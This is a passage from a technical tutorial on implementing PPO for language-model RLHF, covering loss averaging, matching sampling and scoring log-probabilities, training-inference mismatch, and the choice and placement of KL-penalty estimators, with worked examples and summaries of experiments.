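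Lambert suggests that per-sequence averaging can push a model away from long answers and that per-token averaging can encourage them. But the direction must also depend on the advantages, because under per-sequence averaging each token in a long completion gets less reinforcement if the completion was good and less punishment if it was bad. Lambert's numbers illustrate the weights and don't come from a training run, so they can't show which effect is larger in a small PPO exercise.

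PPO implementations differ in how they average the policy loss. Lambert's PPO code averages per sequence, while verl, a widely used training library, averages per token by default (verl documentation, *Trainer Interface*). Lambert (2026), in *Q&A 1*, argues that per-token averaging can help when the training signal varies from token to token, as a KL penalty does. When the only reward is for a correct final answer, a sequence-level advantage remains natural. PPO with GAE has a different advantage at every token, so per-token averaging is a sensible default. When completions have equal length, the three methods differ by at most a constant factor, so a student whose completions all have 24 tokens can use any of them.

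Splitting a minibatch into microbatches can change how the loss is averaged without anyone noticing. Suppose a program is meant to average per token but processes the two completions above one at a time to save memory. If it averages their mean losses, 2.8 and 1.9, it gets the per-sequence result of 2.35 instead of the per-token result of 2.20. To keep the per-token average, it must divide each microbatch's summed loss by the number of completion tokens in the whole minibatch.

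## Generation settings and matching log-probabilities

Even with correct masks, the code can compute the wrong probability for each token. PPO assumes that the log-probabilities in its loss describe the distribution the tokens were sampled from. Many generation settings change this distribution, but the code that later scores the tokens leaves them out unless the implementer adds them.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show what a mismatch does to the update. Let $q$ be the distribution that the tokens came from and $\pi_\theta$ the one that the code scores. Following earlier work by Marek and Ryabinin, they split the expected update after a given prefix (the prompt and the tokens so far) into two terms:

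$$\mathbb{E}_q[\hat{A}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_q[\hat{A}]\;\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla\log\pi_\theta] + \text{Cov}_q(\hat{A}, \nabla\log\pi_\theta)$$

The covariance term favors tokens with higher advantages than the alternatives, as PPO should. The other term, the drift, is zero when $q = \pi_\theta$, because probabilities sum to one. When $q$ and $\pi_\theta$ differ, $\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$ equals $-\nabla\text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The update then pulls the policy toward $q$ wherever the average advantage is positive and pushes it away wherever the average is negative, regardless of which token was better. Whitening doesn't prevent this, since it sets the mean advantage to zero across the batch but not after each prefix. Li and colleagues were studying mismatched software, but the same algebra applies when the sampling temperature is left out of the log-probability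 calculation.

### Computing the log-probabilities

This function follows the helper in Lambert's lecture, with position indices and a temperature added:

```python
def token_logprobs(model, ids, attention_mask, position_ids, temperature):
    logits = model(ids, attention_mask=attention_mask,
                   position_ids=position_ids).logits     # (B, L, vocabulary)
    logits = logits[:, :-1].float() / temperature        # (B, L-1, vocabulary)
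    targets = ids[:, 1:].unsqueeze(-1)                   # (B, L-1, 1)
    return logits.log_softmax(-1).gather(-1, targets).squeeze(-1)
```

The two slices apply the one-column shift, and `gather` selects the sampled tokens' entries. The completion mask needs its first column removed to match, and `ids` must be the copy in which 0 replaces out-of-vocabulary padding IDs. Using the same function for the old policy, the current policy and the reference model prevents many mismatches between them.

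Without the shift, the code looks up each token in the logits computed after that token, which gives the probability that the same token comes next. A positive advantage then makes repetition more likely. As with wrong position indices, all three models share the error, so the first ratios and KL readings look normal. If the reward counts full stops, the bug may look like successful training, because completions with many full stops get positive advantages and the update makes the policy more likely to follow one full stop with another. An independent check is to pass a single unpadded text to a Hugging Face model as both input and labels. The library shifts the labels itself, so the loss it returns should equal minus the mean of the function's output at temperature 1.

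Lambert advises using `log_softmax` instead of taking a softmax and then its logarithm, because the logarithm magnifies rounding errors in very small probabilities. The conversion to float32 also limits rounding errors, but it can't restore digits that the model has already lost. This matters for GPT-2, whose logits are large negative numbers. In the example from the 2023 post by Huang and colleagues, two of the logits after the comma are −111.30 and −110.94. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent only multiples of 0.5 in that range, so it stores them as −111.5 and −111.0. A tiny weight update may therefore leave a logit unchanged or move it by 0.5. An increase of 0.5 multiplies the token's probability by about 1.65, which takes the ratio well past the clipping limit of 1.2. GPT-2's 124 million parameters take up only about half a gigabyte in float32, so a student can avoid the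 problem by using float32 throughout.

### Temperature

Generation code divides the logits by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax. A value below 1 sharpens the distribution. If the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 changes them to 0.88 and 0.12. If the scoring code leaves out the temperature, it still records 0.8 and 0.2.

Suppose both tokens have an advantage of +1, so there is no reason to prefer either. The expected gradient on the first token's logit is 0.88 − 0.80 = 0.08, so the update makes the more likely token even more likely. The mismatch persists after each update because the sampler sharpens the updated policy too. When advantages are mostly negative, the same error flattens the distribution.

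OpenAI's 2019 code divides the logits by the sampling temperature before computing log-probabilities. When Huang and colleagues left this step out in 2023, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse. They call the test informal and give no figures or explanation. The drift would be enough to cause such a rise, but so could the KL penalty itself, because averaging unscaled log-probability differences over samples drawn at temperature 0.7 doesn't give a true KL divergence and can produce a negative value.

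The reference model's logits have to be divided by the temperature too. If only the policy's logits are divided, the KL penalty is nonzero on the first rollout, even though the two models are still identical. The simplest choice is to sample at temperature 1, which needs no scaling. A student who prefers the more coherent text that GPT-2 produces at 0.7 can keep that temperature, as Huang and colleagues did in their 2024 summarization runs. The temperature-scaled distribution should then be treated as the policy throughout the training loop.

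### Truncation, penalties and minimum lengths

Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both then rescale the kept probabilities to sum to one. If the kept tokens held a share $Z$ of the probability, each was sampled with probability $\pi_\theta(a|s)/Z$, so the log-probability under the full distribution, $\log \pi_\theta(a|s)$, is too low by $-\log Z$. With $Z = 0.7$, the gap is 0.36 per token.

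The gap cancels out of the ratio because the old and current log-probabilities both ignore $Z$, but the drift remains. Here $\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$ equals $\nabla\log Z$, so a positive average advantage shifts probability from the excluded tokens to the kept ones, narrowing the policy even if this doesn't improve the reward. Applying the same truncation when scoring isn't a good fix, because after a few updates a sampled token may fall outside the kept set, which makes its log-probability minus infinity. OpenAI's code avoids the problem by sampling from the whole vocabulary, with `top_k=0` and `top_p=1.0`.

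A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. The `transformers` library multiplies negative logits by the penalty and divides positive ones by it. Even a penalty of 1.2 moves a GPT-2 logit of −111 to −133, which makes the token billions of times less likely, so the sampler almost never uses a token twice. In an exercise that rewards full stops, the policy could learn to put nearly all its probability on the full stop while the samples hardly change.

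A minimum length sets the probability of EOS to zero until the completion is long enough. This makes little difference while the policy gives EOS a low probability. But once that probability reaches 0.5, every other token is twice as likely during sampling as under the unmasked policy used for scoring. The policy also has no samples of stopping early to learn from.

Students often end up with such settings without choosing them. `generate` picks the most probable token every time unless the caller passes `do_sample=True`, and when sampling it has long defaulted to a top-k of 50. A model can also come with its own sampling settings, which may fill in whatever the caller leaves unset. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the recommended temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95 to measure one model's benchmark scores, but generated new text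 at temperature 1 with no truncation to compare log-probabilities between programs. For PPO, passing every neutral value explicitly is safest: a temperature of 1, `top_k=0`, `top_p=1.0`, a repetition penalty of 1 and no minimum length.

### Sampling past EOS

OpenAI's 2019 code always samples 24 tokens, even if one of them is EOS, whereas `generate` normally stops at EOS. To reproduce the older behavior, Huang and colleagues set both `eos_token_id` and `pad_token_id` to `None` in the model's own `generation_config`. Passing `generate` a new `GenerationConfig` with these values doesn't work, because the model's configuration restores the EOS ID. They also set `min_new_tokens` and `max_new_tokens` to the same number. The minimum has no effect here, because it works by suppressing EOS and no EOS ID is set.

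Generating a fixed number of tokens keeps the arrays simple, but GPT-2 starts a new, unrelated document after EOS. If the program passes the whole text to a reward function that counts full stops, the policy earns reward for the second document. If the program cuts the text for the reward but not for the loss, PPO assigns credit to tokens that could not have affected the score. The reward text and the loss both need to end at the first EOS. Decoding with `skip_special_tokens=True` makes the mistake harder to see because it removes the EOS and runs the two documents together.

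The two reproductions give conflicting accounts of whether OpenAI's 2020 summarization code stops generating at EOS or samples past it. The difference doesn't affect training if the program truncates responses at EOS. Each token depends only on earlier ones, so the tokens up to EOS have the same distribution either way.

### Dropout

Dropout randomly zeroes some of a network's activations during training, so two passes over the same text give different log-probabilities. Huang et al. (2024) warn that this makes the KL penalty unreliable and moves PPO's probability ratios away from 1 in the first epoch. PPO may then clip a token's ratio because of this noise, before the policy has changed.

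Hugging Face models load with dropout off, but calling `model.train()` activates the 10 percent dropout rate in GPT-2's configuration. Calling `model.eval()` turns dropout off again without stopping gradients from flowing. Setting the dropout rates to zero in the configuration is more robust, because some memory-saving features work only in training mode.

### Checking that the ratio starts at 1

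*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) recommends checking that every probability ratio is 1 on the first minibatch of the first epoch. If any ratio differs, the program has failed to reconstruct the distributions it used at rollout. The test should look at the largest and smallest ratios on completion tokens, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the mean. In float32, both should match 1 to about four decimal places. Running the test at the start of every rollout adds almost no compute.

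The test compares two scoring passes, so it misses any error they share. For example, leaving the temperature out of both passes still gives ratios of exactly 1. A second test compares the stored log-probabilities with the sampler's own. With `output_scores=True` and `return_dict_in_generate=True`, `generate` returns the logits for each step after applying temperature, truncation and penalties. A log-softmax of these logits gives each token's sampling log-probability. The table shows which test should catch each bug.

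| Bug | Ratio starts at 1? | Stored values match the sampler's? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout on during updates only | No | Yes |
| Temperature missing from the update pass only | No | Yes |
| Temperature missing from both scoring passes | Yes | No |
| Top-k, top-p or a repetition penalty left on | Yes | Usually not |
| Logits not shifted in either scoring pass | Yes | No |
| Stored log-probabilities shuffled differently from the tokens | No | Yes, before shuffling |
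| Old log-probabilities refreshed at every step | Yes | Yes, at rollout |

Neither test catches the last bug, which appears only after the first optimizer step.

### Stale and refreshed log-probabilities

Several mistakes can keep the ratio at 1 so that clipping never starts, but they have different effects on learning.

If the program recomputes the old log-probabilities at every step and detaches them from the gradient, the ratio is always 1 but its gradient is still $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. The policy keeps learning from the reward, but without PPO's limit on how far it can move. If the program doesn't detach them, the gradients of the numerator and denominator cancel exactly, so the policy loss has zero gradient. The policy loss also provides no gradient if the code mistakenly uses the stored log-probabilities as the current ones. PyTorch may not raise an error even then, because the value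 loss still has a gradient. When the value head shares the policy's transformer, the value loss also changes the policy, so the samples and the KL divergence drift as if PPO were working.

To separate these cases, a student can take one optimizer step on a batch, confirm that the ratios have spread out, and check that the policy loss on its own gives a nonzero gradient. Huang and colleagues' 2023 post reports that after two epochs of OpenAI's original code, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.23, with a clip fraction of 0.5 percent. With PyTorch's version of the Adam optimizer, they ranged from 0.40 to 1.81, with a clip fraction of 2 percent. Both clip fractions are below Lambert's rough guide of 5 to 30 percent for a healthy run, so a low clip fraction early in training doesn't prove that the old log-probabilities are wrong. A clip fraction of exactly zero with every ratio at 1 does point to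 a bug.

The opposite error is to keep an old policy for too long. Some programs store it as a second copy of the model but don't update the copy after each rollout. The ratios then start further from 1 with each rollout, and clipping removes more of the gradient. Running the first-minibatch test on every rollout catches this error, which a single run at the start of training would miss.

### When a separate engine generates the text

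Larger projects generate text with a fast inference engine such as vLLM and compute gradients with separate training code. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the two can assign very different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. For some tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other 0. They also had to patch vLLM to return the probabilities it actually sampled from.

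The generation and training programs compute different log-probabilities partly because of rounding and partly because they add the same numbers in different orders. BF16 stores 7 bits of a number's fractional part, compared with 10 for FP16, an older 16-bit format. Qi and colleagues identify BF16 as the root cause and report that switching to FP16 nearly eliminates the mismatch. FP16 covers a smaller range of numbers, so it needs loss scaling, which multiplies the loss to keep small gradients from rounding to zero. Rounding creates a gap only when precision is low and the calculations differ, so removing either condition should help.

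*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) took the second approach, using a generation engine called VeXact whose log-probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. With VeXact, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO kept a reward of about 0.93. With vLLM and old log-probabilities recomputed by the trainer, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665. Using vLLM's own log-probabilities as the old ones avoided the collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4.

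When the trainer recomputed the old log-probabilities, the KL divergence between the current and old policies looked normal for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling. The ratio test can't detect a mismatch between the engine and the trainer in this setup either, because the ratio starts at 1 when the trainer computes both log-probabilities, however far apart the two distributions are.

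*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore separates PPO's usual ratio from a mismatch ratio:

$$k_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(a_t|s_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(a_t|s_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}$$

PPO clips the probability ratio that comes from updating the model's weights, but it does not clip $k_t$. Yao and colleagues correct for $k_t$ with truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's gradient by $\min(k_t, C)$. The cap $C$ keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating the update. The correction needs an extra forward pass, which Qi and colleagues report takes up about 25 percent of training, but a PPO loop that recomputes its old log-probabilities already makes this pass. Li and Liu show that the bias from per-token importance weights can grow with the square of the completion's length. Weighting whole completions removes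 the bias, but the variance can then grow exponentially with length.

The right correction also depends on the cause of the mismatch. Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, under two kinds of mismatch. In one, the sampler stored its weights in an 8-bit format. In the other, the sampler kept the initial weights while the trainer continued to update its own. Their method, score centering, removes the drift by subtracting the sampler's average gradient after each prefix.

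| Method | Accuracy with 8-bit sampler | Accuracy with stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no correction | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Importance sampling with centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The untrained model scored 8.2 percent, and training with a matching sampler raised this to 46.5 percent. PPO did badly with stale weights partly because it took its old log-probabilities from the trainer just before each batch, instead of from the weights that had generated the text. Marek and Ryabinin found that PPO can train with a stale sampler, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference in results to this choice of old policy.

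A classroom run that calls `generate` in float32 on the model it is training has almost none of this mismatch. Mixed precision, with generation in float32 and updates in BF16, is the most likely way to introduce it. The ratio test detects the mismatch if the old log-probabilities come from a float32 pass, but not if both scoring passes use BF16.

If a student adds vLLM for speed, ordinary BF16 rounding is probably harmless over a few dozen rollouts. Li and colleagues used vLLM in BF16 as their matching sampler, and the model learned well for 40 steps. But a run as long as OpenAI's, with about 1,950 rollouts, is within the range where the larger Qwen3 model collapsed. It is unclear how far that result carries over, because those experiments used mathematical reasoning tasks instead of short continuations with a KL penalty.

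Forgetting to send the updated weights to the engine is a more immediate danger, since it recreates the stale sampler in the table. Passing text instead of token IDs between the two programs can also cause a mismatch. The policy may generate a word as two tokens where the tokenizer would use one, so decoding and re-encoding the completion gives the trainer tokens that the policy never sampled. Logging $k_t$ reveals both problems if the engine returns its log-probabilities and the trainer aligns them with its own. swift's *Training Inference Mismatch* describes an option that records such measurements without changing the training. One of them is the effective sample size, $1/\mathbb{E}[(w/\mathbb{E}[w])^2]$ for importance weights $w$, which is 1 when all the weights are equal. In Li and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter run with a stale sampler, importance sampling began to fail at step 11,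 when this measure fell below one half.

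## Estimating and applying the KL penalty

Once the log-probabilities are correct, computing the KL penalty takes one subtraction per token. The result restrains the policy if it goes into the reward but may not restrain it at all if it goes into the loss, so two programs that subtract the same numbers can train very different policies.

For one prompt $x$, the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model is

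$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero if the two models give every completion the same probability, and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of the models. Here the divergence weights each completion by its probability under the policy, so it is large when the policy often writes text that is unlikely under the reference model, while text that the policy never writes adds nothing. Most papers call this order the reverse KL and the opposite order the forward KL, though some swap the names.

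No program can compute this sum, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{113}$ possible completions of 24 tokens. But the sum is an average of the log-ratio over the policy's own completions, so the program can estimate it by averaging over the batch PPO has just sampled. The log-ratio is itself a sum over tokens, so a logged KL can be either a total per completion or an average per token, and the two are easy to confuse. A divergence of 6 for a 24-token completion is 0.25 per token.

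### Three estimators

RLHF code uses three formulas for the contribution of one sampled token. They come from a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*. Let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)/\pi_\theta(a|s)$ be the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Then

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = (u - 1) - \log u$$

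The first estimator is the log-ratio from the definition, so its average is exactly the KL divergence. It is noisy, though, because it is negative for many tokens and the positive and negative values have to cancel.

The second estimator, $k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}k_1^2$, avoids the cancellation. For samples from the policy, the average of $u$ is 1, because $\sum_a \pi_\theta \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}} = 1$. Since $u = e^{-k_1}$, expanding the exponential gives $1 - \mathbb{E}[k_1] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[k_1^2] - \dots = 1$. When the two models are similar, the later terms are tiny, so the average of $k_1$ is close to the average of $k_2$. This approximation makes $k_2$ biased, and the bias grows as the models move apart.

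The third estimator, $k_3$, is $k_1$ plus a control variate, a quantity with a known average that tends to cancel the noise. The average of $u - 1$ is zero, so $-\log u + \lambda(u-1)$ is unbiased for any $\lambda$. The best $\lambda$ is hard to compute, and Schulman chose $\lambda = 1$ to keep $k_3$ from being negative. This works because $\log u$ never exceeds $u - 1$.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reference model gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The true KL divergence is 0.6 log(0.6/0.7) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.2) + 0 = 0.0291.

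| | Policy | Reference | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.154 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| Token B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.405 | 0.082 | 0.072 |
| Token C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average under the policy | | | 0.0291 | 0.0318 | 0.0291 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.250 | 0.033 | 0.028 |

On average, $k_1$ and $k_3$ equal the true KL divergence, and $k_2$ is 9 percent too high. A single $k_1$ sample has a standard deviation almost nine times the KL divergence, so about 74 independent tokens are needed to reduce the standard error to the size of the KL divergence.

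Schulman tested the estimators on normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$, and the bias of $k_2$ was only 0.2 percent. At a true KL of 0.5, the standard deviations of $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ were 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true value, and the bias of $k_2$ was 25 percent. The advantage of $k_3$ over $k_1$ therefore nearly disappears when the distributions are far apart.

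PPO code often logs a second KL divergence, between the current policy and the old one. It is usually far smaller than the divergence from the reference model, and students sometimes confuse the two. In the 2023 post, Huang and colleagues list an `approxkl` of 0.00037 after two epochs of OpenAI's original code. `approxkl` is half the mean squared difference in log-probability, which is $k_2$, a good choice for two policies this close together.

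### What a negative reading means

In the example, 60 percent of sampled tokens give a negative $k_1$. This is normal, as is a negative average over a small batch. But the true divergence can't be negative, so the average of $k_1$ over many completions should fall below zero only by about as much as sampling noise allows. To estimate that noise, a student can sum $k_1$ over each completion and divide the standard deviation of the sums by the square root of the number of completions, which gives the standard error of their mean. A mean several standard errors below zero, or one that stays negative rollout after rollout, points to a bug.

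A KL estimate that stays negative usually means that the tokens weren't sampled from the distribution that the program scores. If the sampler in the example always takes the most likely token, it picks A every time and $k_1$ is always −0.154. Truncated sampling, or a temperature applied in sampling but not in scoring, can cause a milder version of this error. The program may also have reversed the subtraction or included padding tokens in the average.

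A negative mean $k_1$ signals a bug and also harms training. The program subtracts $\beta k_1$ from the reward, so the penalty becomes a bonus that PPO will try to increase. Huang and colleagues suggest that PyTorch's version of the Adam optimizer, which takes larger early steps than OpenAI's, may lead to negative KL by making the policy concentrate on the penalty. Larger steps could worsen an existing mismatch between the distribution the policy samples from and the one it scores. They can't be the whole explanation, because when the two distributions are the same, the expected $k_1$ can't be negative, whatever the policy's weights.

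Because $k_3$ is never negative, it hides the problem. With the sampler stuck on token A, $k_3$ is 0.013, a value that a healthy policy close to its reference model could also produce. The mean of $k_1$ is worth logging even when training uses another formula.

### The value and its gradient

A good estimate of the KL divergence doesn't automatically give a good gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trace the problem to the product rule. The policy's weights affect the average of an estimator $K$ in two ways, by changing the value of $K$ for each token and by changing which tokens the policy samples:

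$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[K] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla K] + \mathbb{E}[K\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$$

Each formula behaves differently in the loss than in the reward. Adding $\beta K$ to the loss produces only the first term, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed. Subtracting $\beta K$ from the reward as a plain number produces only the second term, through the policy gradient.

The reference model doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so it drops out of the derivative, leaving $\nabla k_1 = \nabla\log\pi_\theta$. This averages to zero under the policy because probabilities sum to one. Putting $k_1$ in the loss therefore adds noise to the gradient without keeping the policy close to the reference model. Putting it in the reward, as PPO traditionally has, gives an unbiased estimate of the full gradient of the KL divergence.

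The derivative of $k_2$ is $k_1\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so using $k_2$ in the loss gives an unbiased gradient for a single choice of token, even though $k_2$ is a biased estimator of the KL. The derivative of $k_3$ is $(1-u)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to the gradient of $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, with the two models in the opposite order. Using $k_3$ in the reward gives the correct gradient minus the gradient of $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$.

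The table gives the expected gradient on each token's logit in the three-token example. Gradient descent subtracts these numbers, so a correct penalty should raise A's logit and lower B's.

| Estimator and place | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient of the KL divergence | −0.110 | 0.113 | −0.003 |
| $k_1$ in the reward | −0.110 | 0.113 | −0.003 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
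| $k_2$ in the loss | −0.110 | 0.113 | −0.003 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | −0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.010 | 0.013 | −0.003 |

While the two models are similar, $k_3$ is a fair approximation in the loss, but in the reward it has about a tenth of the right strength here. It can also push the policy away from the reference model. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the reference model gives it 0.2. With $k_1$, sampling this token adds $3.0\beta$ to the reward, which pushes its probability back up. With $k_3$, sampling it subtracts $16.0\beta$ from the reward, which pushes its probability even lower.

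### Several tokens and several epochs

An early token in a completion can lead the policy into text where it differs greatly from the reference model. Tang and Munos point out that a KL loss on each token misses this effect, even with $k_2$, because it doesn't penalize a token for the divergence that follows. The full gradient multiplies $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ by the sum of $k_1$ from token $t$ to the end. PPO can account for this effect with almost no extra work. When the penalty is in the per-token rewards, GAE carries later penalties back to earlier tokens, exactly at $\lambda = 1$ and approximately at 0.95.

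After PPO's first update on a batch, the samples no longer come from the current policy. If the KL penalty is in the reward, it is part of the advantage, so PPO's probability ratio and clipping apply to it too. A penalty in the loss needs its own importance weight, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) both stress. Liu and colleagues say that implementations commonly omit this weight.

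A $k_1$ term in the loss goes from useless to harmful in the later steps. As with a mismatched sampler, the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is no longer zero when the samples come from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and descending on $k_1$ pushes the policy away from the one that generated the text. This can continue without limit, because making the stored tokens less probable always lowers $k_1$. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports this kind of failure in diffusion language models. With $k_1$ as the loss, the KL estimate fell far below zero and the gradients kept growing.

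*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the low-variance value of $k_3$ with the gradient of $k_2$ by using $k_2 - \text{sg}(k_2) + \text{sg}(k_3)$, where sg stops the gradient. PPO implementations that put $k_1$ in the reward don't need this expression.

### What the training runs found

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition problems from MATH, with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They used a policy gradient without a value head, sampled five answers per problem and made one update per batch.

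| Configuration | Gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Unbiased | Stable, with the best final accuracy |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable at several values of $\beta$; otherwise much like no penalty |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Biased | Stable, with lower final accuracy |

Llama was unstable with $k_1$ in the loss at every $\beta$ except 0.1. Qwen was more stable, although the paper contradicts itself on whether the Qwen run at 0.1 was stable. Noise that the zero-mean term adds to each update probably caused the instability.

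At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's accuracy with $k_1$ in the reward was 6.2 percent higher than with $k_3$ in the loss on mathematics, and 19.1 percent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's gains were larger on mathematics (15.9 percent) than on science (3.7 percent). These are relative improvements, averaged over tasks. Shah and colleagues measured the policies' entropy and divergence from the reference model, but neither explained the gap.

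Tang and Munos saw less difference when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same MATH problems and plotted reward against KL divergence. With $k_1$ in the loss, the model drifted furthest for a given reward. At $\beta = 0.001$, the correct gradient and $k_3$ in the loss gave similar curves. Tang and Munos think this is because the two orders of the KL divergence are nearly equal when the models are close. That can't fully explain the result, since Shah and colleagues found a gap with penalties at least 50 times as strong, which should have held the models closer together. A coefficient of 0.001 may be so weak that an error in the penalty's gradient hardly matters. Tang and Munos also measured reward during training, while Shah and colleagues measured accuracy afterwards.

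Tang and Munos removed the reward and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL divergence alone. The correct per-token gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while using $k_3$ in the loss reduced it little. Also counting each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster than the per-token gradient did. In a smaller test with 100 possible actions and a known reward, training with $k_3$ in the loss converged to a different policy from the intended one. The intended optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, but with $k_3$ in the loss the optimum is $\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}/(c - r)$, where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

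Liu and colleagues ran the experiment closest in model size to a student's, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics for about 200 steps. With $k_1$ in the loss, the curves were almost indistinguishable from those with no penalty, even at $\beta = 0.5$. Using $k_2$ in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference model than using $k_3$ did.

None of these experiments was a small RLHF run. The main comparisons used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics, with an exact answer check instead of a learned reward model, and Shah and colleagues allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens. The algebra also holds for GPT-2, so $k_1$ in the loss will fail there. But the accuracy gaps may not carry over, and a student who swaps $k_3$ in the loss for $k_1$ in the reward on 24-token movie reviews may see no difference. In an extra run that resembled PPO's schedule, with four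 minibatches per batch, Shah and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B still trained stably with $k_1$ in the reward.

### Using the whole distribution at each token

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, worked on a task that many students will recognize, GPT-2 writing positive movie reviews. Their estimator relies on a fact that $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ ignore. The forward pass has already computed the probability of every possible next token, so there is no need to estimate the divergence at that position from the one token sampled. The program can compute it exactly:

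$$D_t = \sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v|s_t)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v|s_t)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Summing $D_t$ over a sampled completion gives an unbiased estimate that is never negative. Statisticians call this replacement of a random quantity by its conditional average Rao–Blackwellization, and it can't increase the variance. In the three-token example, $D_t$ is 0.0291 whichever token the policy samples.

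Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned toward positive reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 completions for each. With one completion per prompt, both $k_1$ and the Rao–Blackwellized estimator gave 6.76, but the standard deviation was 0.16 for $k_1$ and 0.11 for the Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which has about half the variance. The remaining variance comes from which text the policy samples, so exact sums at each token can't remove it.

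The same test gave $k_3$ an average of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54, far worse than $k_1$. $k_3$ does badly because rare negative reviews that were likely under the original model are very unlikely under the tuned one, which makes $u$ enormous. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability, but $k_3$ would also come out too low if the completions that should bring the average of $u$ up to 1 almost never appeared in the sample. They applied $k_3$ to whole completions, whereas RLHF code normally applies it to each token and adds up the results, which keeps the ratios much smaller. Their result shows that $k_3$ is not always the better estimator, but it doesn't show that per-token $k_3$ is this unstable.

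They also trained GPT-2 with each gradient, using an algorithm related to REINFORCE instead of PPO. Over five runs, reward and KL divergence varied much less with the Rao–Blackwellized gradient than with the $k_1$ gradient. They then trained 18 models with each gradient at values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 and selected the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. The Rao–Blackwellized gradient produced 76 percent of the selected models, and 95 percent of those with a KL divergence below 5.

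Replacing $k_1$ with $D_t$ in PPO's per-token reward removes the penalty's direct effect on the choice of token $t$. $D_t$ depends only on the text before token $t$, so every choice of token at that position gets the same penalty. In the three-token example, the penalty would be $0.0291\beta$ for each token, and the expected gradient would be zero. The gradient that Amini and colleagues derive also includes the derivative of $D_t$ itself. A PPO program would have to put $D_t$ in the loss to adjust the probabilities of the current token, and the later values of $D$ in the reward to account for that token's consequences.

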